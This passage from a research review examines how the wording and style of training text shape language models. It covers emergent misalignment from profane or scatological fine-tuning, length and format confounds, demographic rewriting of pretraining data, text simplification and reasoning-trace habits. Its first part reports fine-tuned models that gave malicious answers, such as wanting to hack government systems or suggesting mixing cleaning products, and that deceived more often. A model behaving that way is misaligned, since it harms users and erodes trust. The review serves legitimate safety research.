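The result also depends on how misalignment is defined. Many of the profane model's answers were unusual for a commercial chatbot but not harmful. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it answered with a global minimum wage and extreme redistribution of wealth. When offered a wish, it answered with a request for a body so that it could experience the physical world. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if it shows malicious intent towards people or promotes something illegal or unethical, and they explicitly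 exclude a desire for more power alone. Under a definition like theirs, most of the model's strange answers would not count as misaligned.

### Correct answers about excrement

Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's smallest model in that series, on 200 answers that were correct but scatological. For example, one answer named dog poo as something you might find on a pavement, and another gave a stool sample as a medical test. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers, and a separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in them. Bostock then asked the fine-tuned model each of the eight standard questions 200 times.

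Most of the answers were harmless, but the model gave harmful ones more often than the original model did, and not all of them were about excrement. Some included a wish to hack into government systems or advice to a bored user to mix cleaning products, which can release toxic gas. The first version of the post compared the trained model only with the original. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, commented that fine-tuning on harmless data can by itself produce 1% to 2% misalignment on these questions. Bostock then had Claude answer the same 200 questions normally and trained a control model on those answers with the same settings, and the control gave fewer harmful answers.

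Bostock pointed out a remaining difference between the arms, which was how unfamiliar the text was to the model at the start. The usual measure is the training loss, the average surprise per token:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens in the answers, and the natural logarithm gives the loss in units called nats. The loss started at about 6 nats on the scatological answers and about 3 on the ordinary ones. A loss of 6 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400, for each correct token, while 3 nats corresponds to about 1 in 20. Training reduced both losses to about 1 nat, a drop of about 5 nats for the scatological answers and 2 for the ordinary ones.

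A model usually has to change more to learn text that is less like what it usually writes, and larger changes may disrupt other things it has learned, including its safe behaviour, whatever the new text is about. Bostock compares the problem to experiments that add a vector to a model's internal activity, where a fair control is a random vector of the same length. Here, a fair control would be text just as unfamiliar as the scatological answers but without unpleasant associations.

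One commenter ran an experiment close to this control, rewriting the scatological answers in mystical language so that the farmer spreading manure became "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". The loss started higher, at about 7 nats, but the model did not become as misaligned. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not determine how harmful a model becomes. However, this was a single informal run, and the starting loss, which measures how surprising the text was, is only a rough guide to how far training moved the model.

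Bostock's experiment is also a weaker test of style than the profanity one, because its two arms train on different answers to the same question. For example, "dog poo" and "fallen leaves" are not two wordings of the same claim. However, unfamiliarity is probably an even bigger problem for the profanity experiment, because its control model trained on its own writing, which should have had a very low loss from the start.

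### How format and length change the effect

The presentation of harmful or odd training content can change how much misalignment follows. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) puts the same content into both ordinary conversation and computer code. One of its datasets consists of unpopular tastes. In the conversational version, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and the assistant says it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence.

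The conversational format, which resembles the test questions, produced more misalignment than code. Changing the format cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. This is strong evidence that the rate does not depend on content alone, although the rewrites sometimes changed the content too. When Li and colleagues turned a piece of insecure code into advice, the advice included a claim, absent from the original, that fixing the flaw would be "unnecessary fussiness".

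Length can be equally misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied how easily a misaligned model recovers. They took 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one written by GPT-4o, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, testing it repeatedly during training. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky answers did not bring it back, so the model seemed to have recovered almost instantly and become immune to the risky advice.

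Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths and repeated the training, the near-instant recovery largely vanished, and training on risky advice could make a recovered model misaligned again. They found similar trends with medical advice.

They did not test why length had this effect. One possibility is that 40 long answers give a model more text to learn from than 40 short ones. Another is that shortening the safe answers removed some of their warnings, which are a large part of what makes financial advice safe. The matched answers would then differ in content as well as length. The study also used only one model. Wang and colleagues saw a fast recovery in GPT-4o too, after 35 training steps with four examples of secure code in each, so quick recovery may be real in some settings. But anyone who reports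 it now needs to show that the two sets of answers were equally long.

The same concern applies to the profane rewrites, because their instructions did not mention length and adding swear words to a text usually makes it longer.

### A new persona or a disturbed model?

There are two main explanations for why a harmless but unusual style might cause harm. On the persona reading, a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of people from its training text, and fine-tuning changes which kind it imitates. A commenter on Bostock's post describes this as something like a Bayesian update. For a character c and training data D,

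P(c | D) ∝ P(c) × P(D | c)

Suppose a model starts as a mixture of 99% polite assistant and 1% foul-mouthed character, and the foul-mouthed character is 1,000 times as likely to give the training answers. Training on those answers moves the odds in favour of that character from 1:99 to 1,000:99, so it now makes up 91% of the mixture. The character's other habits also become more likely, including any that never appeared in the training text. This calculation shows how training on a harmless trait could also produce harmful ones, although fine-tuning does not literally perform it.

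The other explanation is that learning unfamiliar text changes many of the model's parameters, and some of those changes weaken the safe behaviour that developers trained in earlier. If so, the style's associations matter little, and any equally unfamiliar text should have a similar effect.

The best direct evidence for personas comes from Wang and colleagues. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. One feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in models trained on bad advice. Other influential features corresponded to sarcasm. Because the researchers changed the features directly, this is better evidence than a correlation.

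Emergent misalignment also can't be just the loss of earlier safety training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which had been pretrained but never safety-trained. It often gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. The model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to embed the questions in a programming task, and some answers were hard to distinguish from ordinary insecure code.

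However, Wang and colleagues found a clear case of disturbance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written text, such as answers to maths questions and working code. Within 5 to 10 training steps, some models began giving answers that the judge rated as misaligned. One model suggested politely asking a neighbour to stay off the lawn and, if that failed, urinating on the lawn every morning. These answers were milder than those of models trained on bad advice, and they came alongside incoherent ones. Among models with little incoherence, misalignment was below 1%. The feature for morally questionable characters was also not very active.

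GPT-4o then made minimal rewrites of four of these datasets, many so slight that a reader would hardly notice them. The rewrites targeted no trait, so they were in effect a placebo, yet models trained on them were less incoherent and less misaligned than models trained on the originals. This is probably because the rewrites brought the text closer to GPT-4o's own habits. An experimenter who compares human originals with a model's rewrites could easily mistake this benefit for an effect of the new style.

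*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture of causes using human answers to chemistry questions. Training on the most upvoted answers produced some broad misalignment, so poor answer quality was evidently not the only cause. Training on the most downvoted answers to the same questions produced more.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) tried to measure how much of the change is disturbance. They had models from four families play 100 characters and fill in a questionnaire about moral values ten times as each. Consistency, measured as the inverse of the standard deviation across repeated answers, fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code.

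The harmful data still had an effect of their own. After secure code, an unstable answer usually moved by one point on the six-point scale, while after insecure code it often moved by two or more. General damage to the models' abilities is an unlikely explanation, because none of the four families showed a detectable loss on MMLU, a general knowledge test. GPT-4.1's overall alignment score was as high after secure code as before, but Qwen3's fell from 93 to 82 after secure code and to 61 after insecure code, so about a third of its decline occurred without any harmful content.

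Li and colleagues argue that a misaligned model has not simply switched to an evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data, and found that the fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to closer prompts. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. When they instead told the original models to act evil, using a broader set of prompts, the average correlation was close to zero. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from whichever layer of the model gave the best result. The finding makes a complete change of character unlikely, but the models could still have an evil persona that appears mainly in contexts similar to the fine-tuning data.

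A third possibility is that the model, though neither evil in character nor damaged, uses its new style in the wrong contexts. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its own domain, but models carried the learned behaviour into domains where it was inappropriate. On questions about gender equality, misalignment rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Similarly, a blunt, swearing voice that does little harm in an answer about a seed vault might do a great deal in a reply to someone in distress.

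The profanity results fit the persona reading fairly well. The author thought that all the answers sounded like someone who swears a lot, and that even the harmful ones were closer to ordinary human nastiness than to the cartoonish evil reported in other studies. But the model also became less coherent, as the disturbance reading predicts. Training another arm on inoffensive text with the same starting loss would show how many of the 10 malicious answers to attribute to the swearing itself.

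### Different kinds of misalignment behind one score

A single misalignment score can't separate these explanations, because a spiteful model and a confused one can get the same score. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control or violating privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice to users. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) builds on this observation with EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, abusive language and dangerous advice, with about 400 test items for each.

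For each behaviour b, EMERGE compares the rate before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

Δ_b = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The denominator is the largest possible increase in the behaviour's rate. If deception rises from 60% to 80%, Δ is 0.5, because the rate rose by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points. The benchmark leaves out test items from the same subject area as the training data, and measures coherence and general ability separately. Two judges from different developers score every answer.

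Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. For 12 of these, they also trained controls on the same prompts with harmless answers, and the controls showed almost no change. They compared the results with the misalignment rate on the eight questions of Betley and colleagues. That rate predicted the overall size of the change well but poorly predicted which behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. On average across models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

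The profanity experiment used only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, which is a real limitation. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two seeds each. In only two models was the version trained on insecure code significantly more misaligned on both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, far more than the model in the profanity experiment. In three others, the difference was significant on one seed but not the other, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.

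Measuring each behaviour separately would be especially useful for a model trained to swear. EMERGE does not count an increase in a behaviour as emergent if the training data directly target it, so more abusive language from such a model would be weak evidence of broader misalignment. If the model deceived or gave dangerous advice more often than a control trained on text of equal length and unfamiliarity, that would be much stronger evidence that the style itself had made it misaligned.

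## What has rewriting pretraining text shown?

The warmth and profanity experiments fine-tuned finished models on a few thousand rewritten chatbot replies. Rewriting pretraining text tests the effect of wording at an earlier stage, when a model learns the basics of language and the world. Few researchers have tried it, partly because of the cost. The main experiments so far have changed demographic terms, reading difficulty, and which words appear together in a document.

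### Demographic terms

In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues at Facebook (2022) set out to replace word-swap rules with a trained rewriter. They hired 524 people through Mechanical Turk, who produced 98,583 rewrites in five months. One worker marked the words in a passage that revealed someone's gender, race or age. A second labelled the group each word referred to, and a third rewrote the passage to change one person's group. About 70% of the rewrites changed gender, and the rest were split almost evenly between race and age.

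The researchers called this collection PANDA and fine-tuned BART, a model with 406 million parameters, to produce similar rewrites. The resulting "perturber" takes a passage, one word from it and a target group, and produces the altered passage. Its rewrites overlapped more with human rewrites than the output of two rule-based programs did, with a BLEU score of 86.7 against 80.6 and 72.3.

They then applied the perturber to RoBERTa's training corpus. In each stretch of 256 tokens, they randomly picked one demographic word and a new group for it. The rewrites replaced the originals, so the corpus stayed the same size. They trained FairBERTa on the result twice, once with 16 GB of text and once with 160 GB, using 256 GPUs for 500,000 steps each time.

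The table compares it with RoBERTa on three tests of bias. HolisticBias measures the percentage of pairs of group descriptions that the model treats significantly differently in otherwise identical sentences. WEAT/SEAT measures the percentage of tests that detect a significant association between a group and another concept. Lower is better on both. CrowS-Pairs measures the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so the ideal is 50.

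| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
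| WEAT/SEAT | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

FairBERTa did better in 10 of the 14 comparisons and worse in three. Gender bias fell in all four gender comparisons, while the results for race and age were mixed. This may be because most of the perturber's training examples changed gender, and because age is hard to rewrite. For example, "I was born 25 years ago" reveals a person's age without any word that would be on a list of age terms. The comparison at 16 GB is better controlled than the one at 160 GB, because at 160 GB the researchers used the published RoBERTa instead of training their own.

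FairBERTa lost no accuracy on six standard language tasks. It averaged 83.3% at 16 GB and 84.7% at 160 GB, compared with 83.3% and 84.3% for RoBERTa. But these tasks measure skills such as judging grammar and recognising sentiment, so they show little about whether the model learned the many false facts in the rewrites. For example, the perturber turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a King Victor, who never existed.

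Four experts audited 300 of the human rewrites, with two checking each one. At least one of the two found a changed fact in 44.7% of them, and an incomplete or incorrect change in 25.7%. Rewriters often changed only some of the pronouns that referred to a person. Qian and colleagues accept the changed facts because their method deliberately creates descriptions of a world that does not exist. In an experiment on gender, though, the changed facts are content drift, because a text about King Victor differs from its source in a historical claim as well as in gender.

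### A replication on small models

Four years later, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), from a team at Cambridge, repeated the experiment with about one 800th of the computing time. It used a BERT-like model designed for the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good models on at most 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. One training run took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

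They first tested word swapping. Like Lu and colleagues, they added the swapped sentences to the originals, which made the corpus 59% larger. As a control, they trained another model on the original corpus plus the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. They compared the models after the same number of training steps, so the larger corpora did not result in extra training.

This control matters because models with better language skills also tended to show more bias, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine BabyLM models and 0.75 across 16 standard ones. Anything that slows learning might therefore reduce measured bias without making the training text fairer. Word swapping did slow learning at first, but the duplicated sentences slowed it by a similar amount and reduced bias only slightly, so most of the benefit came from balancing the genders. Repeating the word-swap training with four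 seeds gave similar results.

Trhlik and colleagues then applied the original perturber, which changed 84.9% of the 128-token passages in the corpus. They left out age because the perturber made more mistakes with it. Bias fell further than with word swapping, and the model's scores on tests of grammar and basic world knowledge rose slightly.

It is not obvious why a fairer mix of people would improve grammar. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the perturber may have improved the word order of badly written sentences. They also attribute some of its advantage over word swapping to more varied vocabulary and sentence structure. If they are right, part of the gain came from these off-target changes.

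Examples from the original study make this plausible. When Qian and colleagues used the perturber to change a narrator's age, it also capitalised "i" and "march". In a passage about Queen Victoria, it changed "sympathised" to the American spelling. These changes are unrelated to demographic groups, but over a whole corpus they would make the text more regular. FairBERTa also scored 3 points higher than RoBERTa at judging grammar with 16 GB of training text, as one might expect if its text were cleaner, although the gap was only 0.2 points with 160 GB.

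Word swapping also added copies and covered only gender, while the perturber replaced the originals and covered race as well. The bias tests include racial stereotypes, so the wider coverage alone could have improved the score. A placebo rewrite would help separate these explanations. For example, an experimenter could run the perturber on a passage about a woman with "woman" as the target group. Any change in the trained model would then come from the clean-up. But the perturber learned from examples that nearly always changed the group, so it might not reliably leave the group unchanged.

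In another experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the sentences their classifiers flagged as toxic, about 3% of the total, to remove the toxicity and keep the meaning. This reduced bias surprisingly little. Deleting the toxic sentences reduced it much more, while deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not. The researchers suggest that the rewrites may have added Llama's own style and biases to the corpus.

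Another possible explanation is that the bias comes from what the toxic sentences claim. A faithful rewrite would make a racist claim polite but keep the claim, whereas deleting the sentence removes both the insult and the claim. To test this, an experimenter could have Llama paraphrase the toxic sentences without making them more polite. If that also changed the bias, the rewriter's imprint would be the more likely cause.

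### Simpler wording

Reading difficulty is more purely a matter of style than gender is, since a text can in principle be made easier without changing what it asserts. Earlier work compared models trained on Wikipedia with models trained on children's books, but these sources differ in subject matter as well as difficulty. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, instead used Llama 3.1 8B to simplify 2 billion tokens of educational web pages for school pupils.

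The researchers had Llama simplify the text one paragraph at a time, because it tended to summarise longer texts. They removed very short and very long paragraphs from both corpora, along with any whose length changed by more than half. The simplified corpus had 1.71 billion tokens and about half as many distinct words as the original. They then trained models of six sizes, from 28 million to 500 million parameters, from scratch on each corpus, using every paragraph once.

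They tested the models in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned each model on seven language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. In the second, they gave the models multiple-choice questions with no further training. The table gives scores averaged over the six sizes.

| Test | Original text | Simplified text | Sizes at which the original did better |
|---|---|---|---|
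| Seven tasks after fine-tuning | 69.0 | 69.2 | 3 of 6 |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 70.7 | 70.8 | 3 of 6 |
| BLiMP supplement (dialogue and questions) | 60.4 | 62.0 | 0 of 6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 58.4 | 58.9 | 2 of 6 |
| EWoK (basic world knowledge) | 54.4 | 53.9 | 5 of 6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 38.7 | 35.9 | 5 of 6 |
| Entity tracking (following objects through a text) | 24.5 | 20.7 | 4 of 6 |

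Simplifying the pretraining text made almost no difference after fine-tuning. At every size, the average scores for the two corpora were within a point of each other, while pretraining on either one improved on an untrained model by about 6 to 9 points. Simplification may even have helped on the BLiMP supplement, where models trained on the simplified text scored higher at all six sizes.

Models trained on simplified text did most clearly worse on school science and entity tracking. On ARC-Easy, the gap was 7 points for the largest model but under 1 point for the 79-million-parameter model, and the 124-million-parameter model did slightly better with simplified text. Such uneven gaps suggest a lot of noise, but Velasco and Roque used one seed for all of their pretraining, so they can't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

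Lost content could explain much of the worse results in science. One original passage about an award said that the American Chemical Society's Green Chemistry Institute had convened the judges, but the simplified version mentioned only "an independent group of experts". Llama did not simplify some paragraphs at all. For example, it replaced an instruction about keyboard shortcuts with a note about providing output in the right format, and the length filter did not remove the note.

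As evidence that the content survived, the researchers report that 79% of the rewritten paragraphs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to their sources. This measure, like others based on embeddings, misses errors. The award sentence scored 0.91. A passage about cities coming to share the same species scored 0.94, although the simplified version first denies that this is happening and then states that it is happening worldwide.

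The size of the effect is also consistent with lost information. Guessing on four-option questions gives about 25% accuracy, so simplification reduced the models' lead over guessing on ARC-Easy by roughly a fifth. If this lead is proportional to the number of relevant facts in the corpus, dropping or blurring a fifth of those facts would explain the whole loss. That is plausible for a corpus in which a quarter of the paragraphs shrank to less than 80% of their length. But this calculation is rough, and nobody has counted the missing facts.

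Performance did not clearly drop after fine-tuning, which is consistent with the lost-facts explanation, since many of the fine-tuning tasks supply the text the model needs. Lost facts explain the entity-tracking result less well, because that task tests whether a model can keep track of things described in the question. Shorter sentences might give a model less practice at this. The result is also fragile, because several of the models scored barely above the 20% expected from random guessing.

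Two other differences between the corpora could have contributed. The simplified one had 15% fewer tokens, and the largest models were short of data, with only about four tokens per parameter, while a common guideline is 20. Llama also wrote the simplified text, while people wrote the original, so the effect of simpler text is mixed with the effect of machine writing. A third corpus, paraphrased by Llama at the original reading level, would separate these two effects. Velasco and Roque acknowledge that the simplifications may contain invented or altered content. Their results support only the conclusion that models this small can learn about as much grammar from simple text as from complex text.

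### Changing what a model sees just before it learns a fact

Rewriting a whole corpus changes many things at once. Nadkarni and colleagues developed a more targeted, three-stage method that changes only the documents thought to matter for a particular behaviour, in a short stretch of training.

1. Select test items that show the behaviour at some point in training, such as questions that the model has just begun to answer correctly.
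2. Find the documents in the preceding stretch of training that match those items.
3. Modify the matching documents, return to the model saved before that stretch, and train it again.

The effect is the difference in behaviour between models retrained on the modified stretch and models retrained on the original one. The second group is essential because choosing questions by how a model answered them exaggerates how well or badly it does. On questions that one OLMo 2 model had answered correctly, an identical rerun with the original data scored between 78% and 90%, depending on the model and test. Without the reruns, the researchers would have attributed this 10 to 22 point drop to their changes.

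The researchers applied the method to two versions of OLMo 2, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the first case study, they tested whether a model learns a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, from documents that mention both names. They selected facts that the model got wrong at every saved state up to some point in training and right from then on. In the stretch of training just before that point, they replaced every document that contained both names, which was 0.5% to 4.7% of documents. The replacements were unrelated documents from later in training, nearly all exactly the same length as the originals.

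Accuracy fell, but it remained 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. The models therefore learned many of the facts without seeing the two names together in that stretch of training. They may have already been close to learning them from earlier documents, or may have inferred them by combining several texts.

Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely. This meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, but accuracy on other facts barely changed, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the result. Replacing the matching documents with others about the same kind of relation, such as a different country and its capital, had much the same effect as replacing them with unrelated documents. This suggests that the particular pair of names matters more than the general subject.

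The second case study, the pronoun experiment described earlier, is the only one of the three that edits text instead of exchanging documents. Its test sentences contain two professions and a pronoun, and the model has to identify which person the pronoun refers to. The researchers chose sentences that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the profession and wrong when it did not.

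The pronoun changes touched 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens. Bias fell in both models for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female, and it fell more in the smaller model. This is good evidence that very small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour if the changes are closely related to the test. The evidence about the gender associated with a profession is limited because the researchers did not check whether each pronoun referred to the person with that profession, so the edits also changed the gender of other people in the same document. It is also limited because the researchers had only 29 and 18 test pairs for the 7-billion-parameter model.

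In the third case study, the researchers used questions such as what herpetologists study, for which they could not find relevant documents by matching a pair of names. They searched instead with BM25, which scores shared keywords, and with DPR, which compares embeddings. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents. The table shows the percentage of the selected questions that the models answered correctly after retraining.

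| Model and test | Original documents | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU (57 subjects) | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA (science) | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| 1B, SciQ (science) | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

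Even with BM25, the models kept between 34% and 78% of their lead over the baseline, partly because the searches were imprecise. GPT-5 judged that only 10% to 61% of a sample of the matched documents, depending on the test and method, contained enough information to answer the question. Replacing the others would do little to remove the knowledge, and relevant documents that the search missed would remain.

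BM25 found more relevant documents than DPR, which may explain its larger effect. But it also tended to select longer ones. For example, the BM25 replacements for SciQ changed 19% of the tokens for the smaller model and 26% for the larger one, compared with 10% and 14% for DPR. Some of BM25's apparent advantage could therefore come from replacing more text.

The fact and retrieval studies test content, because exchanging documents changes what a corpus asserts. A much larger experiment on the behaviour of AI systems also tests content. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, then asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in situations an AI assistant might face. The models chose the misaligned action 45% of the time after ordinary training, and 31% when text about AI was filtered out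 of the corpus. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI, equal to about 1% of the corpus, raised the rate to 51%, while adding the same amount about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. These large effects come from changing how often the corpus describes AI as good or bad. An experiment on form would keep every such description and change only its wording, for instance by making the same warnings about AI calmer or more alarming.

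### Cost, size and dilution

The alignment study also shows why so few experiments rewrite text on this scale. Each of its training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful GPU. Five runs in each of two arms would take 200,000 hours, not counting the rewriting. The rewriting also takes a lot of computation. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is almost 3,000 times the size of the one Velasco and Roque simplified.

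The compute needed to rewrite pretraining text encourages experimenters to use less demanding rewriters, which may be less faithful. Velasco and Roque ran an 8-billion-parameter model at reduced numerical precision. Qian and colleagues rejected a rewriter that scored slightly better on some measures because it was 16 times slower. An experimenter fine-tuning on 3,000 replies can use a stronger model and check a larger share of its rewrites.

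The obvious way to reduce training compute is to use small models. Trhlik and colleagues used about 700 GPU-hours for their entire project. They found that methods for reducing bias in already trained models had very similar effects on their small model and on BERT. But BERT is also small and old, and they recommend confirming promising results on larger models. Results from small models are especially weak evidence that a trait has no effect. If a model already scores close to chance on a test, as many did on entity tracking, changing its training text cannot lower the score much.

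Retraining a short stretch is another way to save, but it dilutes the change. Suppose that 20% of the pronouns in documents about some profession are female. The experimenter makes all of them female between steps 5,500 and 6,000, the stretch that Nadkarni and colleagues used for pronouns in their smaller model. If such documents are spread evenly through training, the female share of everything the model has seen is then

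(5,500 × 0.20 + 500 × 1.00) / 6,000 ≈ 0.27

Even a complete reversal raises the overall share by only about 7 percentage points. Recent text may influence a model more than earlier text, which would explain why bias fell noticeably despite this small change. If so, the effect could be temporary, since ordinary text later in training might restore the bias. Nadkarni and colleagues measured bias only at the end of the modified stretch.

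Making the change near the end of pretraining might avoid this problem. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their added documents by including them only in the last 10% of training, and some of that benefit remained after fine-tuning. It is unknown whether the effect of a change in wording would last as well. If it did, experimenters could start from a large finished model and rewrite only the final portion of its pretraining text.

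## Does the form of worked reasoning matter apart from its correctness?

Many models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer, and developers train new models on such traces. A trace may go straight to the answer, or it may check intermediate results, set subgoals, or backtrack, which means abandoning a failing approach and trying another. An experimenter can vary these habits separately from whether the answer is right. In the number game Countdown, for example, a player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. Here are three traces for the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32.

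- Direct and correct: "30 − 25 = 5. 5 + 3 = 8. 8 × 4 = 32."
- Backtracking and correct: "30 + 4 = 34. 34 − 3 = 31, which is too low. Start again: 30 − 25 = 5. 5 + 3 = 8. 8 × 4 = 32."
- Backtracking and wrong: "30 + 4 = 34. 34 − 3 = 31, which is too low. Start again: 30 − 25 = 5. 5 + 4 = 9. 9 × 3 = 32."

If habits matter more than correctness, a model could learn more from the wrong trace with backtracking than from the direct, correct one.

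### Teaching a model to check and backtrack

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared two small models from 2024, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both on the game Countdown with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded attempts more likely. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

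The researchers suspected that Qwen started with better reasoning habits. They had GPT-4o-mini count four habits in each model's traces: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than both Llama and a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters. This could matter a great deal, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits a model already shows some of the time.

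To test the idea, the researchers taught the models the habits directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 1,200 Countdown games for each of five combinations of habits, under instructions to use only the habits in that combination. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 1,000 traces of each kind and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then improved as much as Qwen had. After Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened its backtracking and verification but weakened the other two. Every combination included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether verification or subgoals would help without it.

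Two control arms used traces with no reasoning. One left the working empty, and the other filled it with as many placeholder tokens as the real traces had. Llama scored only about 30% to 35% after training on either, so longer traces alone do not explain the gain. In another arm, every trace showed the habits but ended in a wrong answer. Models trained on these did as well as models trained on correct traces.

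However, the placeholder traces contain no arithmetic, so Llama might have gained from any worked arithmetic, with or without backtracking. An experimental arm trained on direct, correct solutions would test this.

### The same habits in web text

Another experiment by Gandhi and colleagues comes closer to such an arm. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to search OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for documents that showed the four habits and documents that showed almost none. The model then rewrote each document as a question, some thoughts and an answer. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens. The researchers continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other, then trained it on Countdown with reinforcement learning. Llama matched Qwen after pretraining on the text with the habits, but improved little after pretraining on the text without them.

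The same model rewrote both sets, so its influence on the text largely cancels out when they are compared. But the sets are not counterfactual pairs, because they came from different documents, and pages with a lot of checking may cover different or harder mathematics. The rewriter was also explicitly told to include the habits in one set but got no such instruction for the other.

### How much backtracking?

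Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the missing comparison in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*. They wrote programs that solve puzzles by search and print traces of the working with a chosen number of backtracks, so the traces contained no text written by a language model. They fine-tuned models on these traces, then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved. In Arc-1D puzzles, the solver has to find the rule that transforms a row of cells.

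| Task | No backtracks | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D (0, 1, 2 or 3 backtracks) | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Countdown (0, 1, 2 or 3) | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Sudoku (0, 1, 5 or 10) | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |

On Countdown, a single backtrack raised accuracy by about 31 points over direct solutions, which is strong evidence that backtracking itself helps there. Two other models also did best with one backtrack, as did the newer Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 47.6% with one and 35.2% with none. But three backtracks were worse than none for Qwen2.5-3B, and on Arc-1D all three of the main models did best without any. The Sudoku scores of zero suggest that training sometimes failed outright, so the best number of backtracks for that task is uncertain. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) also found that backtracking traces are not always better than direct ones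 when a model is trained only to imitate them, without later reinforcement learning.

### Corrupting the steps, then their order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, took the opposite approach, keeping the reasoning habits and damaging the content. They first collected 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model built for long reasoning, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them without reinforcement learning. This raised Qwen's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then altered the traces in various ways and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on each version.

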